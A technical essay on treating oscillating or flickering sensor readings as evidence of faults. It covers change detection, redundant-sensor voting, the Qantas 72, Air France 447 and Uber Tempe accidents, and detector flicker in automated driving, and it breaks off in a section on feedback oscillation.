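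The delays in the table are for the worst case, in which the count is at zero when the door opens. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of Gary Lorden's work, he developed the first theory of this worst case in 1971 and used it to prove that CUSUM is close to optimal when false alarms are rare. Later work, reviewed in *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure when readings are independent.

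CUSUM needs no estimate of how often changes happen. An agent that has such an estimate can use Shiryaev's method, which is the hidden Markov filter with switching in one direction only and an alarm when the posterior probability of a change passes a threshold. *Quickest Change Detection* reports simulations with a 1% chance of change per step and a change as large as one standard deviation of the noise. Cutting the probability of a false alarm from 0.56% to 0.056% raised the average detection delay from 13.9 readings to 18.6.

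### Oscillation as evidence of a fault

When the readings strictly alternate, the CUSUM count moves between zero and one, so it never raises an alarm. This is correct if the question is whether the door has opened for good. But ten perfectly alternating readings should also make the agent doubt the sensor, and neither CUSUM nor the simple filter can represent that doubt.

If the door stays where it is, five of the ten readings are right and five are wrong, whichever state it is in. The probability of the sequence is

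$$0.8^5 \times 0.2^5 \approx 0.0001.$$

If the door is steady, every order of five "open" and five "closed" readings has the same probability, so the regular pattern makes no difference. Allowing for a 1% chance of a real switch at each step raises the probability of these readings only to 0.00011.

Now suppose that the sensor is flapping. It ignores the door and inverts its own last reading 95% of the time. The first reading could be either value, so the same sequence has a probability of

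$$0.5 \times 0.95^9 \approx 0.32.$$

This is about 3,000 times higher. An agent that initially saw a one-in-a-thousand chance that the sensor was flapping should now put that chance at 75%, and two more alternating readings would raise it to 94%.

Aircraft makers use oscillation as a sign of failure. A fault in an airliner's flight controls can make a control surface oscillate, which puts extra load on the structure. The Airbus A380 detects such faults by counting oscillations. *A sliding mode observer approach to oscillatory fault detection in commercial aircraft* (Keijzer, Engelbrecht and colleagues, 2023) proposes another detector.

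A ratio of 3,000 favours one explanation over another, but *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* warns that the winner of such a comparison may still account for the data very badly. A perfect sensor on a door that really swings between open and closed 95% of the time is a third explanation, and it does exactly as well as the flapping sensor, since both give the sequence a probability of 0.32. More readings from the same sensor could not distinguish the two, so the agent has to know something about how doors behave or get a report from another source.

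### Adding the hypothesis that the sensor is broken

An agent that is sure the sensor is flapping should ignore its readings and apply only the first step of the filter. If it was 99.7% sure that the door was open when the flapping began, its confidence would fall smoothly to 91% after ten steps and 57% after a hundred. Without the fault hypothesis, its confidence would jump with every reading and first fall below 50% at the 43rd. An agent that suspects a fault can also have the sensor checked, which is better than opening or closing the door.

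In *Sensor Validation Using Dynamic Belief Networks*, Nicholson and Brady (2013) built a filter of this kind for a laboratory where light beams track a robot. In one example, three beams divide a row into four regions, and the agent does not know where the robot starts. The first beam reports a crossing into region 2, and the filter gives that region a probability of 88%. Then the third beam reports a crossing from region 4 into region 3, and the filter gives regions 2 and 3 a probability of 48% each.

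The third beam then reports that the robot has crossed back into region 4 and returned to region 3. These reports are consistent with its earlier one, so the filter now gives a 95% probability that the robot is in region 3 and that the first beam's report was almost certainly false. The filter also updates its estimate of where the robot started. An earlier version assumed that the beams were never wrong, so it could only treat this combination of reports as impossible.

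So far the filter allows for false reports without attributing them to a particular sensor. Nicholson and Brady therefore add a variable for whether each sensor is working or defective, and carry it forward from step to step so that one bad report affects how the agent reads the next. But if the model lets a defective sensor recover at any time, the agent can lose track of the fault two steps after a single plausible reading. It would then repeatedly go back to trusting a sensor with an intermittent fault. As an alternative, they suggest treating a defective sensor as defective until somebody reports a repair, while allowing that it can sometimes give correct readings.

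The designer still has to describe what a broken sensor does. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) calls this need for fault models the disadvantage of existing probabilistic methods. *Particle-Filter-Enabled Real-Time Sensor Fault Detection Without a Model of Faults* (2016) explains that engineers should know how a working sensor behaves but may be unable to predict every way it can fail.

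An agent can use a vague fault model, but it will need more readings to detect a fault. Suppose its only fault hypothesis is that a broken sensor gives "open" and "closed" at random. Ten alternating readings then have a probability of about 0.001, only nine times higher than for a steady door with a working sensor. If the agent initially gives a fault one chance in a thousand, it would need 32 alternating readings before a fault became the likelier explanation, compared with nine under the flapping model. However, the vague model would also detect faults that have no regular pattern.

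Dereszynski and Dietterich (2012), in *Probabilistic Models for Anomaly Detection in Remote Sensor Data Streams*, used a single general fault model to find sensor failures in air temperatures recorded every 15 minutes in an experimental forest in Oregon. Their method found failures about as accurately as the specialist who had been removing bad data by hand. It combined the fault model with a detailed description of how temperature normally varies over short and long periods, so much of the model described the weather rather than the ways thermometers break.

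### How the wrong model misleads the filter

A filter can become nearly certain of one of its hypotheses even if all of them are false. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives an example that fits the door sensor. The model allows only two rates of "open" readings, 0.2 for a closed door and 0.8 for an open one. If the true rate is 0.5, because the sensor is broken and its readings are random, both hypotheses are equally wrong. The agent should stay undecided, but it has a good chance of becoming strongly convinced of one of them.

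If an agent assumes the door is steady, each surplus reading for one state multiplies the odds of that state by four. With 100 random readings, there is a 76% chance that one value leads by four or more, which makes the agent at least 99.6% sure of a state it has learned nothing about. Strict alternation is far less harmful to this agent because the two values are never more than one reading apart. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) studies the same effect in the reconstruction of evolutionary trees. It shows that a finite set of data can even strongly support the worse of two wrong models when the models err in opposite directions.

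Allowing for real switches caps the agent's confidence at 99.7%, but does not make a broken sensor informative. In models with very many hypotheses, the problem can also persist indefinitely. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* cites a result by Grünwald and Langford in which the filter's own assumptions produce chasing, with the posterior always favouring some bad hypothesis but repeatedly changing which one.

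The assumed switching rate can also be wrong. If the agent does not know the rate, or how reliable its sensor is, it has to estimate these along with the state, as *Optimal models of decision-making in dynamic environments* (2018) points out. *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments* (2016) shows that exact estimation requires tracking more quantities with every observation, and develops approximations for this reason.

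People can learn switching rates reasonably well. Glaze and colleagues had participants judge which of two triangles on a screen was producing a series of stars, while the chance that the source would switch varied from 5% to 95% between blocks of trials. The rates implied by their choices had a correlation of 0.72 with the true rates.

However, learning the rate can make matters worse when the sensor is at fault. Suppose an agent sees a long alternating series, assumes its sensor is 80% accurate, and concludes that the door itself switches 95% of the time. Its belief that the door is open then settles at 98% after every report of "open" and 2% after every report of "closed". Thresholds of 0.82 and 0.18 no longer prevent needless changes of action, because each reading moves the belief past both. If the sensor is flapping and the door has never moved, the agent will change its action at every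 reading while being nearly certain of the door's state.

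## Redundant sensors that disagree

An agent with one door sensor can't tell whether the door is repeatedly opening and closing or the sensor is faulty. With a second sensor, it can detect a fault when the readings disagree, and with a third, it can usually identify which sensor is wrong. Aircraft carry three sensors for many important measurements, so their computers need a rule that turns three readings into one value.

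A majority vote outputs whatever most of the sensors report. It suits yes-or-no reports such as "door open". Numerical readings seldom match exactly, so the designer sets a tolerance and the agent averages the readings that agree within it. Middle-value selection outputs the median reading.

A reliability-weighted average uses every reading but gives more weight to accurate sensors. If sensor i reports xᵢ and its errors have a variance of σᵢ², the estimate is

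$$\hat{x} = \frac{\sum_i x_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

A prediction check compares each reading with the value the agent expects from earlier readings. It rejects any reading too far from that value and averages the rest.

Suppose three sensors measure an aircraft's angle of attack, the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. Sensor A normally has half the error variance of B or C, so it gets half the weight, and B and C get a quarter each. The vote has a tolerance of 1 degree. The prediction is 2.3 degrees, and the check accepts readings within 2 degrees of it. If no reading passes, the agent outputs the prediction.

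| Situation | A | B | C | Majority vote | Middle value | Weighted average | Prediction check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three work | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| A spikes | 50.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 26.5 | 2.4 |
| B and C fail together | 2.2 | 9.1 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 9.1 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| The angle really jumps to 6 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.3 |

When only one of three sensors is faulty, the middle value is always one of the two good readings or lies between them, however large the error. The weighted average lacks this protection because its weights describe how accurate the sensors are when they work, and A no longer works. Even if A had only 1% of the weight, the spike would move the average by about half a degree.

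The prediction check is the only rule that still works when two sensors fail together, but it also rejects three correct readings when the angle really jumps. If it kept rejecting them, the agent would keep its old estimate. A common remedy is to increase the agent's uncertainty each time it rejects all the readings, which widens the range it accepts until the readings pass.

### Faults that the sensors share

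If each of three sensors is wrong with probability p at a given moment, independently of the others, the chance that at least two are wrong is

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

If three sensors each fail independently with probability p = 0.001, the chance of a wrong majority is about three in a million. Suppose that a fraction c of each sensor's failures has a cause that affects all three, such as ice or a shared power supply. This adds roughly cp to the chance of a wrong majority. If c is only 1%, that is an extra ten in a million, more than three times the original risk. Adding sensors of the same kind doesn't reduce this extra risk, because the shared cause affects them too.

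*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on a later accident, describes a test flight of the Airbus A340 in December 1991. The aircraft had one angle-of-attack sensor on the left of the fuselage and two close together on the right. The two on the right were temporarily wrong in the same way, so the flight computers rejected the correct one on the left.

Airbus's redesigned rule, which went into service on the A330 and A340, used the middle value for most measurements, but for angle of attack it averaged sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, on the right. It still compared all three sensors to find faults. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. This protected the average from a single spike, but it had a flaw that nobody noticed for 16 years.

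### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an A330, was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of the three units that process its air data began to mix false spikes with correct readings. The unit's processor had probably attached the label for one measurement to the value of another. The unit sent the spikes on as valid data.

The flight computers checked the angles 25 times a second and had two defences. If a unit's reading strayed from the median for more than one second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight. They also started a 1.2-second hold as soon as sensor 1 or 2 strayed. When the hold ended, they accepted the next average of those two sensors without comparing it with the third.

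Airbus later reproduced the first dive in a simulation with two spikes from sensor 1:

| Time since the first spike began | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Computers' action | Angle used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | normal | normal | average the two | 2.3° |
| 0 seconds | spike | normal | start the hold | 2.3° |
| Up to 1.2 seconds | normal again within a second | normal | keep holding | 2.3° |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | accept the new average | 26° |
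| About 1.6 seconds | normal | normal | limit the rate of change | falls gradually from 26° |

The one-second rejection rule was in effect a debouncer, and neither spike lasted long enough to trigger it. The second spike also got past the hold because it was present when the hold ended, just as periodic disturbances with the right timing defeat a debouncer. A limit on how fast the angle could change then prolonged the error, because it applied to the return from 26 degrees but not to the jump up. About 0.4 seconds of bad data produced a nose-down command that lasted about 1.8 seconds.

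At 26 degrees the aircraft would have been close to or in a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift because they meet the air too steeply. Two protective functions responded by moving the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4 and 6 degrees to push the nose down. The captain pulled back on his stick at once, but this had no effect until the nose-down command ended. The aircraft pitched to 8.4 degrees below the horizon and lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. It lost another 400 feet in a second, weaker dive less than three minutes later.

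The first dive threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

Middle-value selection would have ignored these spikes, because the other two units worked normally throughout, but it would still have been vulnerable to the fault from the 1991 test flight. The redundant computers did not help. After the first dive, a monitor detected a mismatch inside the computer that was moving the elevators, and a second computer took over, but it made the same mistake in the second dive. Each computer had two channels that checked each other and ran software written by different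 teams. Both teams had worked from the same specification, so all the computers shared the flawed rule.

In its safety assessment, Airbus had considered what would happen if two air-data units failed at once, and put the chance below one in a billion per flight hour. It had concluded that no failure of a single unit could cause such a dive. Airbus knew that spikes occurred, but had seen very few on any one flight.

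The ATSB found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on these aircraft, mainly because units rarely failed in this way. The failure had occurred only three times in 128 million hours of unit operation. In 2006 the same unit had produced false stall warnings for half an hour without any reported effect on the flight path. The rule could therefore filter out a great many spikes, but one badly timed pair was enough to make it fail.

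The redesigned software still averages sensors 1 and 2, but it no longer has the 1.2-second hold. It compares the three sensors in additional ways and checks each for oscillation. If any of these checks finds a problem, the software rejects the affected unit for the rest of the flight.

### The stall warning on Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009 another A330, Air France flight 447, crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, the French accident investigators, concludes that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

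The flight computers normally used the median of three airspeeds. If one deviated from the others, they dropped it and averaged the other two, and if those two then disagreed, they rejected both. Ice can block several probes at once, so the computers also checked for a fall of more than 30 knots in one second. This check, a kind of prediction check, detected that the speeds were unreliable. The computers switched to a mode with fewer protections, and the autopilot disconnected.

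The co-pilot who took the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed and lost speed, and a stall warning sounded continuously. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose, but the co-pilot kept making nose-up inputs. Neither he nor his colleague ever mentioned the warning.

After 54 seconds the stall warning stopped, although the stall had become much worse. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with an angle of attack above 40 degrees, and the measured airspeeds were below 60 knots. When all three speeds were that low, the system treated the angle of attack as invalid, so the warning could not sound. The designers wanted to prevent spurious warnings, because the angle sensors need enough airflow to give a reliable reading.

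This reversed the feedback to the pilots. When the co-pilot pushed the nose down, the angle decreased, the speeds became valid again and the warning returned. At least twice, he then pulled the nose up, which made the measured speed fall and silenced the warning. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have learned to do the opposite of what was needed.

The recordings can't show whether he reasoned in this way. The reversal did not cause the stall, because the crew had already failed to respond to 54 seconds of correct warning. The BEA thinks it may have made the situation much harder to understand for the captain, who returned from his rest at about the time the warning stopped. The BEA adds that by then it was probably too late to recover.

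### Outputs and handovers during a disagreement

Holding the last good value is safe only while the true value cannot have moved far. If it can change by r per second, the held value may be wrong by rt after t seconds. Airbus chose 1.2 seconds as the longest time the aircraft could use an old angle during a sharp manoeuvre. When the hold ends, accepting the next reading unchecked can let in a second spike, while holding again means acting on an even older value. The agent could repeat the original comparison and use the sensors that still agree. It could also keep a running total of each sensor's deviations, so that many short faults lead to rejection as one long fault does.

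Sensors may also start to agree again before the problem is over. On flight 447, the bars that show pilots which way to steer disappeared from the displays when the speed readings became unreliable, and came back automatically when enough data seemed valid. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning began, they reappeared with an instruction to climb at 1,400 feet a minute. The BEA thinks the co-pilot may have followed them, partly because bars that vanish when data are bad look trustworthy when they return. The autopilot, by contrast, could come back on only if a pilot re-engaged it. The BEA recommended reviewing whether the bars should also require a pilot's action to return.

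A system can also deal with a disagreement by handing control to a person, but that person needs to know what has failed. The computers on flight 447 had detected the bad airspeeds, yet the crew saw only messages about the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The Qantas crew had two minutes between the first spikes and the first dive. They could have prevented the dive only by switching off the air-data part of the faulty unit, and none of the many messages on their screen included that instruction.

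Airbus issued a procedure for this fault eight days after the accident. When the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not dive. It might not have dived anyway, but the case shows how quickly a crew can act on a specific instruction. The pilots of flight 447 had to work out the cause while flying by hand at high altitude. They did not react to the first brief stall warnings, and the BEA warns that this could happen again, because crews in similar incidents had also tended to dismiss such warnings as false.

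A system that marks data as invalid must also decide what to do with the alarms that depend on them. On flight 447 the stall warning was silent both when the angle was safe and when the angle was unknown. A warning that kept its previous state would separate the two:

```
if angle is valid and angle > limit:   warning = on
otherwise if angle is valid:           warning = off
otherwise:                             leave warning as it is

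display "angle of attack unknown"
```

Under this rule, the warning would have sounded continuously from the 54-second alarm until impact, because the actual warning restarted every time the angle became valid. Lowering the nose would no longer have set off the warning. However, a false alarm just before the data were lost would stay on until they came back. The crew would at least know from the message about the unknown angle that the alarm was based on an old reading.

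## Flickering perception in driving systems

A driving system has to infer the presence of a pedestrian from camera images or laser scans, because it has no sensor that measures this directly, as an aircraft's sensor measures angle of attack. It does this with a neural network called a detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label, such as "car" or "bicycle", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The system discards any box that scores below a threshold, for example 0.5.

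A tracker then matches the remaining boxes to objects from earlier frames. The system calculates each object's speed and direction from its change of position between frames, and uses these to predict its path. If that path crosses the car's own, the planner steers or brakes.

An error in perception, the first step, affects all the later steps. If a detector reports only objects that score at least 0.5, a parked car that scores 0.56, 0.52, 0.47, 0.53 and 0.46 in five successive frames disappears twice, although its score changes little. In *Albireo*, Taherin, Cano and colleagues (2026) call a brief miss of a visible object "detector flicker" and attribute it to causes such as partial obstruction, motion blur and changes in lighting. Labels also flicker when two of them fit an object about equally well.

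### A pedestrian who kept changing label

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator at the wheel. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the US transport safety board, reconstructs what the software made of her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Response |
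|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | none |
| 5.2 | other | static | none |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static | none |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | none |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between static and along the next lane | none |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static | none |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | none |
| 1.5 | unknown | static, partly in the car's lane | plan to steer around her |
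| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | suppress braking for one second |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | sound an alarm and plan to slow down |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and usually treated the object as static until it detected the object again under the new label. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software always treated them as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.

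The woman was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the system kept changing her label and losing the record of her movement. Even a modest rate of relabelling can do this. Suppose a tracker needs five successive observations under one label to estimate an object's speed. If the label has a 5% chance of changing between frames, the tracker has those five observations 81% of the time. At a 30% chance, it has them only 24% of the time, however accurate the positions are.

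A steady label would not have been enough, though. Until she reached the car's lane, whenever the software kept the label "vehicle" or "bicycle" long enough to use her earlier positions, it predicted that she would travel along the adjacent lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, which would have let it predict her path from her movement alone. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

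After the crash, Uber changed the software to use an object's earlier positions even when its label changes. A pedestrian cannot turn into a vehicle, so a new label means that the detector has made a mistake, either now or earlier. Her position really does change, and the tracker should follow it. In outline, a tracker can keep the two apart like this:

```
match the new box to a known object by its position
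update that object's position and speed
update the probability of each label
predict a path for each likely label, using the speed
```

If a cyclist passes close to a parked car, a tracker that matches boxes by position alone may give the cyclist the car's history. A change of label should therefore count as some evidence that the box belongs to a different object, but it should not erase the history by itself.

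### One second without braking

When the software finally predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back its planned braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. This delay, which Uber called action suppression, was in effect a debouncer for emergency braking. Uber had added it out of concern that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently.

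If the danger remained after that second, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision. It could decelerate at up to 7 m/s², and the deceleration could increase by at most 5 m/s² each second. If a collision was unavoidable within those limits, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

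A rough calculation, ignoring any brake lag, suggests that the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph within its limits. At that speed, it covered 42 metres in 2.1 seconds. Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, so the software had about 3.5 seconds to predict the collision and still stop in time. Throughout that time, it predicted wrong or static paths for her. When it recognised the danger, 22 metres remained, and the car travelled most of that distance during action suppression.

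Removing the one-second delay alone would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, because deceleration built up so slowly under the old limits. Uber later raised the limit on that build-up to 20 m/s² per second. With the higher limit and no delay, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

The delay also stayed at one second however little time was left before the predicted collision. That leaves four seconds to react when the collision is five seconds away, but only 0.2 seconds when it is 1.2 seconds away. Shortening the confirmation period as the hazard gets closer would avoid this, but it would also let through more false alarms at short range.

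Those false alarms matter because needless hard braking can cause a rear-end crash. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB does not say whether needless braking contributed to any of these.

Designers still face the same choice. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a backup system that keeps false alarms rare by braking only when several consecutive scans agree. In simulations, it braked in 76% of avoidable collisions with something crossing the road (26,276 of 34,663), but missed only 75 of 140,292 cases in which the danger was a braking car ahead. A narrow object such as a pedestrian becomes urgent enough to trigger the brakes only when it is already close. These misses may be acceptable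 in a backup to a better-equipped main system, but Uber's suppression applied to the main system.

After the crash, Uber removed action suppression and let the system brake even when braking could only reduce the force of the impact. It also began leaving on Volvo's own emergency braking, which had been off during the crash, partly because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's.

Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. It reported that this version recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began braking more than four seconds before it. The simulation was Uber's own, and because the software had other improvements too, the result does not show how much keeping her tracking history helped. Uber also reported no increase in false emergency braking without the suppression, but by then it was testing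 on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

### Flashing lights and confidence scores

The detector in Tempe kept changing its label, while emergency lights can reduce a detector's confidence that there is a car at all. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, investigated this after 16 crashes in which Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. They filmed cars fitted with emergency lights through the cameras of seven driver-assistance systems, including a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and five dashcams, and ran the footage through four widely used detectors.

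In the Tesla footage, the detectors' confidence stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. With the lights flashing, it fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4 in three of the four detectors. One of them scored the car at 0.98 in a frame without the lights and at 0.03 in a frame with them. Flare from the lights had changed the colours of the car in the image.

The detectors' confidence rose and fell in time with the lights. The researchers measured one set of lights with a light sensor and found a peak at about 1.3 cycles a second, and all four detectors' scores had a peak at the same frequency. At 30 frames a second, one cycle lasts about 23 frames, so a dip lasting a quarter of the cycle would hide the car for five or six frames in a row. That is long enough to get past many filters designed for isolated errors.

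The effect depended on the lights and on the surroundings. Feldman and colleagues tested 14 flashing patterns, seven on each of two sets of lights. With the blue set, a detector called Faster R-CNN still recognised the car in 90% of frames at a confidence threshold of 0.9. With the red and blue set, its confidence was below 0.4 in 20% of frames. The lights did little harm in daylight. In one test, the detector's lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright light and 0.59 in darkness.

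Three common trackers failed to make up for Faster R-CNN's missed detections, even though trackers keep a record of objects from earlier frames. Their usual purpose is to match a car that reappears to the one detected before. A tracker can do this without reporting the car's position while the detector misses it, in which case the planner still treats the road as empty. Lowering the detection threshold would keep more of the weak detections but also let in more false ones.

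Feldman and colleagues propose a fix called Caracetamol. A neural network removes the flare from each frame, and a copy of the detector, retrained on night-time images with artificial emergency lights, processes the cleaned frame. The original detector still processes the original frame, and the system combines the detections from both.

They tested the cleaned images and retrained detectors on real videos of emergency vehicles:

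| Detector | Average confidence, before and after | Share of scores above 0.5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.50, 0.71 | 51%, 100% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.63, 0.81 | 71%, 95% |
| SSD | 0.49, 0.56 | 47%, 56% |

For YOLOv3, the gap between the lowest and highest scores also shrank from 0.69 to 0.23. The flare removal took about 5 milliseconds a frame, so the system could still run in real time. But the benefit depends on the threshold. The share of YOLOv3's scores above 0.8 fell from 24% to 7%, so a system with a threshold that high would depend mostly on the original detector. The measures also leave out false detections, so they do not show whether retraining made the detectors report more cars that aren't there.

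The study does not explain the Tesla crashes. Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, says in WIRED's *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*, "I do not claim that I know why Teslas crash into emergency vehicles." Feldman and colleagues used a Tesla's camera but had no access to Tesla's detector. They also measured scores on recorded video, so they cannot say how any car would have responded.

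The US road safety regulator investigated the crashes for three years and concluded that Autopilot did too little to make sure drivers paid attention. It also told the researchers that it knew of some driver-assistance systems, which it did not name, that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights. The paper warns that someone could also use such lights deliberately, to disrupt passing cars at random or to target a particular one.

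### Carrying memory from frame to frame

The four detectors in the PaniCar study judge each frame separately, but many newer detectors also use earlier frames. *PQR3D* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) carries confident detections forward through a short series of frames, adjusting for movement, and achieved the best accuracy so far on a standard driving test. *ForeSight* (2025) also gives the detector forecasts of where each object should be.

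A more accurate detector does not necessarily flicker less. Two detectors can each miss a car in ten frames, but the planner faces a very different problem if the misses are scattered than if they are consecutive. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, found that standard scores do not measure such differences. They propose an index of how steady a detector's confidence and its estimates of an object's position, size and heading remain.

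A system can also add memory after the detector without retraining it. The Albireo system predicts each object's next position with a Kalman filter, which tracks position and speed along with their uncertainty. If the detector misses an object it recently saw with high confidence, Albireo reports the predicted box for at most two frames in a row. In Taherin and colleagues' test on 200 dashcam clips, Albireo filled in at least one established object this way in 61% of the frames in which their main detector ran.

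The rescues raised accuracy from 0.577 to 0.617 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of this gain recovered accuracy that Albireo loses by skipping the detector on some frames to save energy. Running the detector on every frame, with no memory, scored 0.609. Allowing rescues for five or eight frames lowered accuracy because boxes stayed on the screen after the objects had moved away.

The limit is easier to understand in seconds than in frames. Those clips had five frames a second, so two frames lasted 0.4 seconds, about half a cycle of the flashing lights. In a worked example of a stopped car ahead, *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) assumes that the tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses and that five more misses lead to a crash. The designer has to weigh the danger of dropping a real obstacle against the danger of braking for one that is no longer there.

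The strongest recent evidence for steadying labels comes from traffic signs. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) tested sign recognition on 50,732 frames of video from Indian roads. The detection accuracy of three existing models was 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the full recordings, which included all the blurred and glaring frames, than on still images selected from them.

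Their own system keeps the last five labels for each sign and takes the most common one. If that label is frequent enough and its average confidence is high enough, the system locks it. Another label can then replace the locked one only if it is also frequent enough and its average confidence exceeds the locked label's by a set margin. This form of hysteresis raised accuracy from 64.75% to 75.33% and added 0.07 milliseconds per processed frame.

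The method suits signs because most of them never change and each is in view only briefly. But if the margin is 0.1 and the system has locked a wrong label at a confidence of 0.95, it may never accept the right one, since confidence cannot exceed 1. That mistake ends when the car passes the sign. If an electronic sign changed its speed limit, the system could also keep the old limit.

The add-on also failed to help a different model, YOLO-TS. When Mishra and colleagues added their tracking, voting and filtering to it, its precision rose from 58.6% to 67.5%, but its accuracy fell from 72.9% to 67.0%. Memory did not improve accuracy here because the steps around it threw away correct detections. One filtering rule, designed to remove small advertisements, relabelled 13.4% of the model's boxes as "unknown", and the tracker withheld another 7.4% of its detections.

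Lane maps have a similar problem. *WASABI* (Uchida, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes software at Sony Honda Mobility that steadies a car's map of which lanes lead into which. On 16 recorded drives, the software reduced how often connections between lanes appeared and disappeared by 63%, and flicker in the labels of lane markings by 30%. Nearly all of the improvement came from cleaning up individual frames, for example by removing duplicate lanes. Connections flipped in 0.142% of cases when the software had no memory of earlier frames, compared with 0.134% when it did.

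The software also reports a new lane only after detecting it in three consecutive frames. With tracking switched off, it reported about 7,000 more correct lanes and only 29 more false ones, a difference Uchida and colleagues attribute to this rule. False lanes evidently tended to last more than three frames, so waiting removed almost none of them.

*TRIM* (2026) takes another approach and trains a monitor to look inside the neural network for signs that the network has missed something. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the monitor scored 0.686 with one frame and 0.704 with several. The extra frames helped a little, but a monitor this weak could not safely decide when to ignore the detector.

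### From flicker to braking

Even with a steady view of the road, a planner may switch between two paths that look almost equally good. In *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025), the planner chooses the candidate path closest to its previous plan, then refines it with current information, because keeping to the old path could mean driving into a new obstacle. On 17 recorded scenes with turns, this method cut the collision rate by 26% and the mismatch between successive plans by 33%, compared with an earlier planner.

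Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, simulated how simple controllers for emergency braking and cruise control respond to false detections of the kind an attacker could cause. When an obstacle appeared and disappeared in alternate frames, the car repeatedly braked and accelerated in 52.4% of runs.

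When the car ahead disappeared from the detections for more than 0.4 seconds on a motorway, the controller treated it as a new obstacle when it reappeared. The controller braked 0.6 seconds late on average and crashed in 27.3% of runs, compared with no such crashes with normal detections. As in Tempe, the system had lost an object's history while the object was still there.

Requiring an obstacle to persist for three frames before emergency braking cut false braking by 63.7%. This does not help when the system stops detecting a real car, so the controller also slowed down whenever detections became unstable. Slowing down reduced motorway crashes from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs and added 6.8% to the average journey time. It is useful because the controller can do it without identifying which detections are right.

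Uber's car had a similar warning in Tempe, where its label for the woman alternated for more than a second while the car was still over 50 metres away. By the same rough calculation, braking at a gentle 3 m/s² from the end of that alternation would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 25. The car would also have arrived half a second later, giving her more time to cross.

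## Responses that feed the oscillation

Some automatic responses make the next reading less stable, and the agent then reacts to a disturbance it caused. Cloudsoft's *consequences of bad health checks in aws application load balancer* describes a simple case. A load balancer, which spreads requests over several servers, regularly sent each server a health check, a small test request that needed an answer from a shared database. When heavy traffic slowed the database, the checks timed out and the load balancer stopped sending the servers requests. The database then recovered, the checks passed, and the returning traffic overwhelmed the database again.

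The engineers had set the alarm to go off only after 15 minutes of downtime, which in effect made it a debouncer. Each cycle was shorter than that, so the alarm never went off.

### How a delay turns a correction into an oscillation

A delay between an action and the reading that reflects it can cause such a cycle even if every reading is accurate. Suppose a service needs 100 servers and has 60. Every minute, an agent reads how many were running a minute earlier and starts or stops enough servers to close the gap between that number and 100. The last column shows an agent that closes only a quarter of the gap each time.

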